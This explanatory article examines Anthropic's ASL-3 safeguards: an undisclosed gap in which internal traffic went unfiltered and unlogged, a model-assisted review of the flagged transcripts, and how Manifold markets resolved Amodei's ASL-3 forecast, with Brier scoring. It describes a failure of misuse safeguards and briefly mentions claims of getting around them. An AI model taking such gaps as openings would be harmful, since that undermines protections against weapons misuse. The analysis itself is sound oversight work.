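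This happened because a software label for internal traffic switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", the novices the protections are mainly meant to stop.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

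The review is reassuring but not conclusive, because it depends on how well one model detected dangerous messages. The short conversations are also only somewhat reassuring, because contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, which gave them plenty of opportunity to ask the dozens of questions that Anthropic assumes in its threat model.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the gap made other, unknown problems of the same kind more likely, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the likelihood of similar mistakes was the right thing to worry about. He was struck by how long such errors last and by their scale. He added that if someone claimed to have got around the protections, there was a good chance the protections had not been running.

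ASL-3 was in force for Opus 4 in the year Amodei named, but with a large gap that Anthropic did not disclose until the following August. Anthropic decided to activate ASL-3 in May 2025 and put safeguards on its public products, and the failure did not affect the controls on the weights. But the ASL-3 deployment rules apply to a company's internal users as well as its customers. They allow weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, give equivalent assurance. On these platforms the vetting was often poor and the logs were missing, so Anthropic fell short of its own standard there from the start through the end of 2025.

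### ASL-3 protections in the 2026 policy

Anthropic called its ASL-3 protections provisional in May 2025, but they have since become a minimum for later models. In version 3.4 of the RSP, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic pledges to "maintain or improve on" them for models that reach the CB-1 threshold. The guards must be at least as robust as the original ones, and the pledge also covers vetted exemptions, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

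Anthropic now uses "ASL" only to describe the safeguards it already has. It stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. Mowshowitz noted in August 2026 that the security of Anthropic's model weights was still at ASL-3.

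## How outside forecasters resolved the question

People who run public forecasts about ASL-3 had to turn the mixed evidence into a single answer. Most did so on Manifold, a prediction-market site where, as The Information notes, traders bet play money. The price of a YES share serves as the crowd's probability, and a market's creator usually writes its criteria and judges the outcome.

These markets were about the event Amodei forecast, not his statement, and they used the 2023 definition of ASL-3, which described models rather than safeguards.

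Mowshowitz created the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* ("LLM" means large language model and "EOY" means end of year). He had run the same market for 2024. The Manifold user cash created *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*. Hedgehog, another Manifold user, created both *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* and *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, which asked whether that system would qualify because of misuse risks rather than autonomy.

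| Market | What had to happen | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mowshowitz, 2024 | In his "best judgment", someone releases an ASL-3 model by the end of 2024 | NO, 1 January 2025 |
| Mowshowitz, 2025 | The same, by the end of 2025 | YES, 23 May 2025 |
| cash | Before the end of 2025, Anthropic or its leaders assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that one of its systems is ASL-3 | cash planned YES, then held back; no stored copy of the page shows a final ruling |
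| Hedgehog, date of the first system | A credible research institution discloses a qualifying system and refers to the ASL framework; the answer is the quarter in which training finished | "Other" (a quarter not on the list), 24 November 2025 |
| Hedgehog, misuse or autonomy | Anthropic clearly discloses that it has trained a model and found it to qualify | "Not yet" for Opus 4; on 24 November 2025 Hedgehog planned to count Opus 4.5 for misuse |

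### Mowshowitz's ruling

Traders on Manifold expected a YES before Anthropic announced anything. The price was 81 per cent on 17 May 2025, five days before the release of Claude Opus 4. They had expected a NO on the 2024 version of the question, which stood at 4 per cent on 30 November 2024, a few weeks after Amodei had called an ASL-3 model that year "still possible". One trader thought OpenAI's o3 might qualify, but the criteria required a release to at least a substantial group of outside testers, and OpenAI had not released it.

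After the Opus 4 announcement, Henri Thunberg, who had bought 2,750 mana (Manifold's currency) of YES, called for the market to resolve YES. A trader with 50 mana on NO disagreed, quoting Anthropic's hedge, and took the market to be about a model's capabilities, not Anthropic's safety measures for it. Eric Neyman pressed Mowshowitz to answer the objection. Someone, evidently Mowshowitz, replied that a model is ASL-3 if the precautions have to be deployed for it, because "that's how actual danger works!"

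The market's text supported Neyman's side. A trader had asked whether the ruling on a model released at the end of the year would wait for Anthropic's judgement, and the answer on the Manifold page was yes, "if the answer isn't obvious". The market resolved the day after Anthropic said it needed more detailed study. Mowshowitz had also allowed for a percentage ruling in cases of genuine uncertainty, although he set a high bar for using it.

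The best argument for his ruling is that the definition he copied concerns the *risk* of catastrophic misuse, and risk depends partly on what people know. If there is a one-in-three chance that a model can give novices serious help, releasing it without safeguards raises the expected harm, even if a later study finds that it can't. Whether it raises the risk "substantially" is a judgement, which Mowshowitz was entitled to make under the criteria.

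He could also have considered autonomy, though nobody in the dispute made that argument. He had interpreted "low-level autonomous capabilities" loosely, as abilities that would tempt reasonable people, for economic reasons, to give a model real tasks with real stakes. Some users of AI coding tools would probably have said that Opus 4 qualified. But he had also promised to adopt Anthropic's definition if the company clarified it, and by then Anthropic no longer thought early signs of autonomy called for ASL-3.

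### An announcement "without hedging"

cash at first took the activation of the ASL-3 Standard as enough and planned to resolve YES the next morning unless someone objected. A user called theincredibleholk did, pointing out on Manifold that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3. cash agreed that this was a relevant form of hedging and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination.

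The probability on Manifold was 72 per cent in a copy of the page archived in April 2025. Shortly after the announcement it was 93 per cent, according to the list of related questions on Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system*. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gave it as 37 per cent some time after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Opus 4 had not changed, but traders had become less confident that Anthropic would make an unhedged statement before the deadline.

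According to a notice on one copy of the Manifold page, Manifold itself manages and resolves the question, so cash may not have made the final decision. Under the written criteria, the question should have resolved NO, because Anthropic did not state outright that a model had the relevant capabilities until 2026, when it said so of Claude Mythos 5.1, too late to count. A lenient judge could argue for YES by citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which states without hedging that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate. But that statement is about safeguards, and cash had defined ASL-3 by what a system can do.

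### Hedgehog's two answers

In the market on the date of the first ASL-3 system, Hedgehog provisionally accepted the Opus 4 announcement on 25 May 2025. The criteria then required a six-month wait in case someone reported that an older model had qualified earlier. Hedgehog also said the announcement would stop counting if Anthropic moved Opus 4 back to ASL-2 during that time. Neither happened, and on 24 November the market resolved to "Other", which covered any date after the first quarter of 2025, the last quarter listed.

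Hedgehog and cash both noticed that Anthropic's announcement hedged on Opus 4's ASL-3 classification. Hedgehog's rule counted the model as ASL-3 unless Anthropic withdrew the classification, while cash's rule did not count it until Anthropic confirmed it. Anthropic did neither in 2025, so the outcome depended on which default the creator had chosen.

Hedgehog was stricter in the market on misuse and autonomy, which required Anthropic to have "found" that a model qualified. When a user asked on Manifold whether the May announcement was enough, Hedgehog replied that it was "a bit dicey, but I think not yet". In November, Hedgehog called Anthropic's system cards "fairly confusing" but thought that Opus 4.5 qualified on CBRN weapons "significantly more clearly than prior models", and gave traders 24 hours to object. Hedgehog made the same choice in another Manifold market, *How many FLOPs will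 go into training the first ASL-3 model?*

The case for treating Opus 4.5 differently is weak. Hedgehog relied on the sentence about appropriate safeguards, but Anthropic had applied those safeguards by comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4, whose own status was unsettled. The wording was firmer, but no new trial with novices supported it. The choice makes no difference to Amodei's forecast, because Anthropic released both models in 2025. "Other" also fits both, so Hedgehog never had to reconcile the two answers.

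These markets were small. Mowshowitz's drew 60 traders, cash's 36, and Hedgehog's two drew 12 and 21. In February 2025, when Hedgehog's market on the date had only seven traders, the prices on Manifold implied a 29 per cent chance that the first ASL-3 system had finished training in 2023 or 2024. A later disclosure could have shown that one had, but 29 per cent was high when nobody had reported such a system.

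### Forecasts and grades elsewhere

Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities instead of betting, seems never to have had a question on ASL-3. After Opus 4 came out, its users wrote questions about the next level, ASL-4. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) opened on 25 June 2025 and concerns the CBRN-4 threshold. It had three forecasters and a central estimate of October 2027. Another question, the source of Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, covers the level as a whole.

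The forecasting company FutureSearch dealt with the ambiguity in advance. Its question *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* resolves YES if Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold or activates the matching safeguards. Under an equivalent rule for ASL-3, the May 2025 activation would have been enough, with no need to argue about the hedge. Such a question is easy to resolve, but a YES does not show whether the model is dangerous.

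Nobody seems to have published a grade for Amodei's ASL-3 forecast specifically. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a sample of predictions about 2025, but his ASL-3 forecast is not among them. It does include his claim that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked "False in the relevant sense". The entry closest to the ASL-3 forecast is from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who expected AI capabilities in 2025 that could cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Taylor marked that "Likely false" because she saw no strong indication of it. She would probably be just as sceptical of Amodei's forecast if she took it as a claim about dangerous capabilities.

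*AI and Biological Risk* also considered the capability itself, equating ASL-3 with reaching CBRN-3. In the second half of 2025, it estimated that AI systems were "not quite there yet" but at most a few months away, with a median estimate of late 2025. This is more favourable to Amodei's timing than Taylor's view, but it was still a forecast, and the post described the danger of existing models as hard to judge.

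Other readers distinguished less carefully between the capability and the safeguards. Lovely described the May announcement as Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had.

### Scoring a forecast of 72 per cent

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score. They write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO) and square the result. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the price of 72 per cent in cash's market in April 2025, the two possible scores are:

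- if the answer is YES, (0.72 − 1)² = 0.078
- if the answer is NO, (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518

A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 under either ruling. The April price scores better than that under the ruling cash first planned, and much worse under the ruling the criteria support. A trader who foresaw in April exactly what Anthropic would do in May could still have scored badly, because the criteria included the words "without hedging".

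A single score is also weak evidence of skill. If an event really has a 72 per cent chance, a forecaster who gives exactly that number will score 0.20 on average (0.72 × 0.078 + 0.28 × 0.518), but any one result will be either 0.078 or 0.518, so it takes many forecasts to tell good judgement from luck. The price had another advantage over Amodei's remark, because traders in April had five more months of news, including Anthropic's February warning that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards.

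Amodei's forecast cannot be scored this way because he gave no number, and his score would depend on the probability someone else assigned to his words. If "I would not be surprised at all" meant 40 per cent, he would score 0.36 after a YES, which is worse than a coin toss, and 0.16 after a NO. If it meant 80 per cent, he would score 0.04 after a YES and 0.64 after a NO.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, did give a number, putting the chance of ASL-3 within six to nine months at "Maybe 50% odds". A trader copied his remark from Hacker News to the 2024 market on Manifold. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The copied remark has no date, so it is unclear when the six to nine months began.

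Forecasts of test results are much easier to grade, because nobody has to interpret a company's announcement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-engineering test that Amodei cited, was 88 per cent. The actual best score was 81 per cent.

### A forecaster who controls the outcome

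Anthropic decided the outcome of its own chief executive's forecast. Perrigo pointed out in TIME that the company also judges its own compliance with the policy. Amodei shares the final decision on a model's safeguards. The Manifold markets provided little independent check because their creators relied on Anthropic's announcements and disagreed mainly about how to interpret them.

One reply is that Anthropic had good reasons not to activate ASL-3 unnecessarily, because the protections cost money and filters sometimes block legitimate users. Claude had more than $2 billion in annualised revenue and competed directly with ChatGPT. Kaplan told Perrigo earlier that May, while Anthropic was finishing the measures, "We really don't want to impact customers". Amodei had also warned on the Lex Fridman Podcast against burdening harmless models.

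This reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic had already done much of the work by the time it decided. In its report on the protections, Anthropic explained that it began implementing them when its latest model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, because it expected that a model in the near future might. Switching them on for Opus 4 therefore took less extra work than the whole programme. Kaplan also said that Anthropic had aimed the filters narrowly at the worst misuse, which limited the inconvenience to other users. He saw a possible benefit too, since other companies might improve their safety practices if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money. The overall burden is hard to estimate.

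Anthropic very probably did not activate ASL-3 to make Amodei's remark come true. He had said only that he would not be surprised, so he would have lost almost nothing if 2025 had passed without an activation. A more realistic concern is that he may have been partly describing the company's plans, since in November 2024 he presumably knew what models Anthropic intended to train. That knowledge made his forecast useful to outsiders, who lacked it, but it also makes the activation weaker evidence that he is good at predicting AI progress.

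The objection is weaker if the forecast was about capabilities, because Anthropic can decide when to apply safeguards but not whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Anthropic still controls most of the evidence. Outsiders could not easily run a decisive trial of Opus 4 because they had no access to a version without its safeguards.
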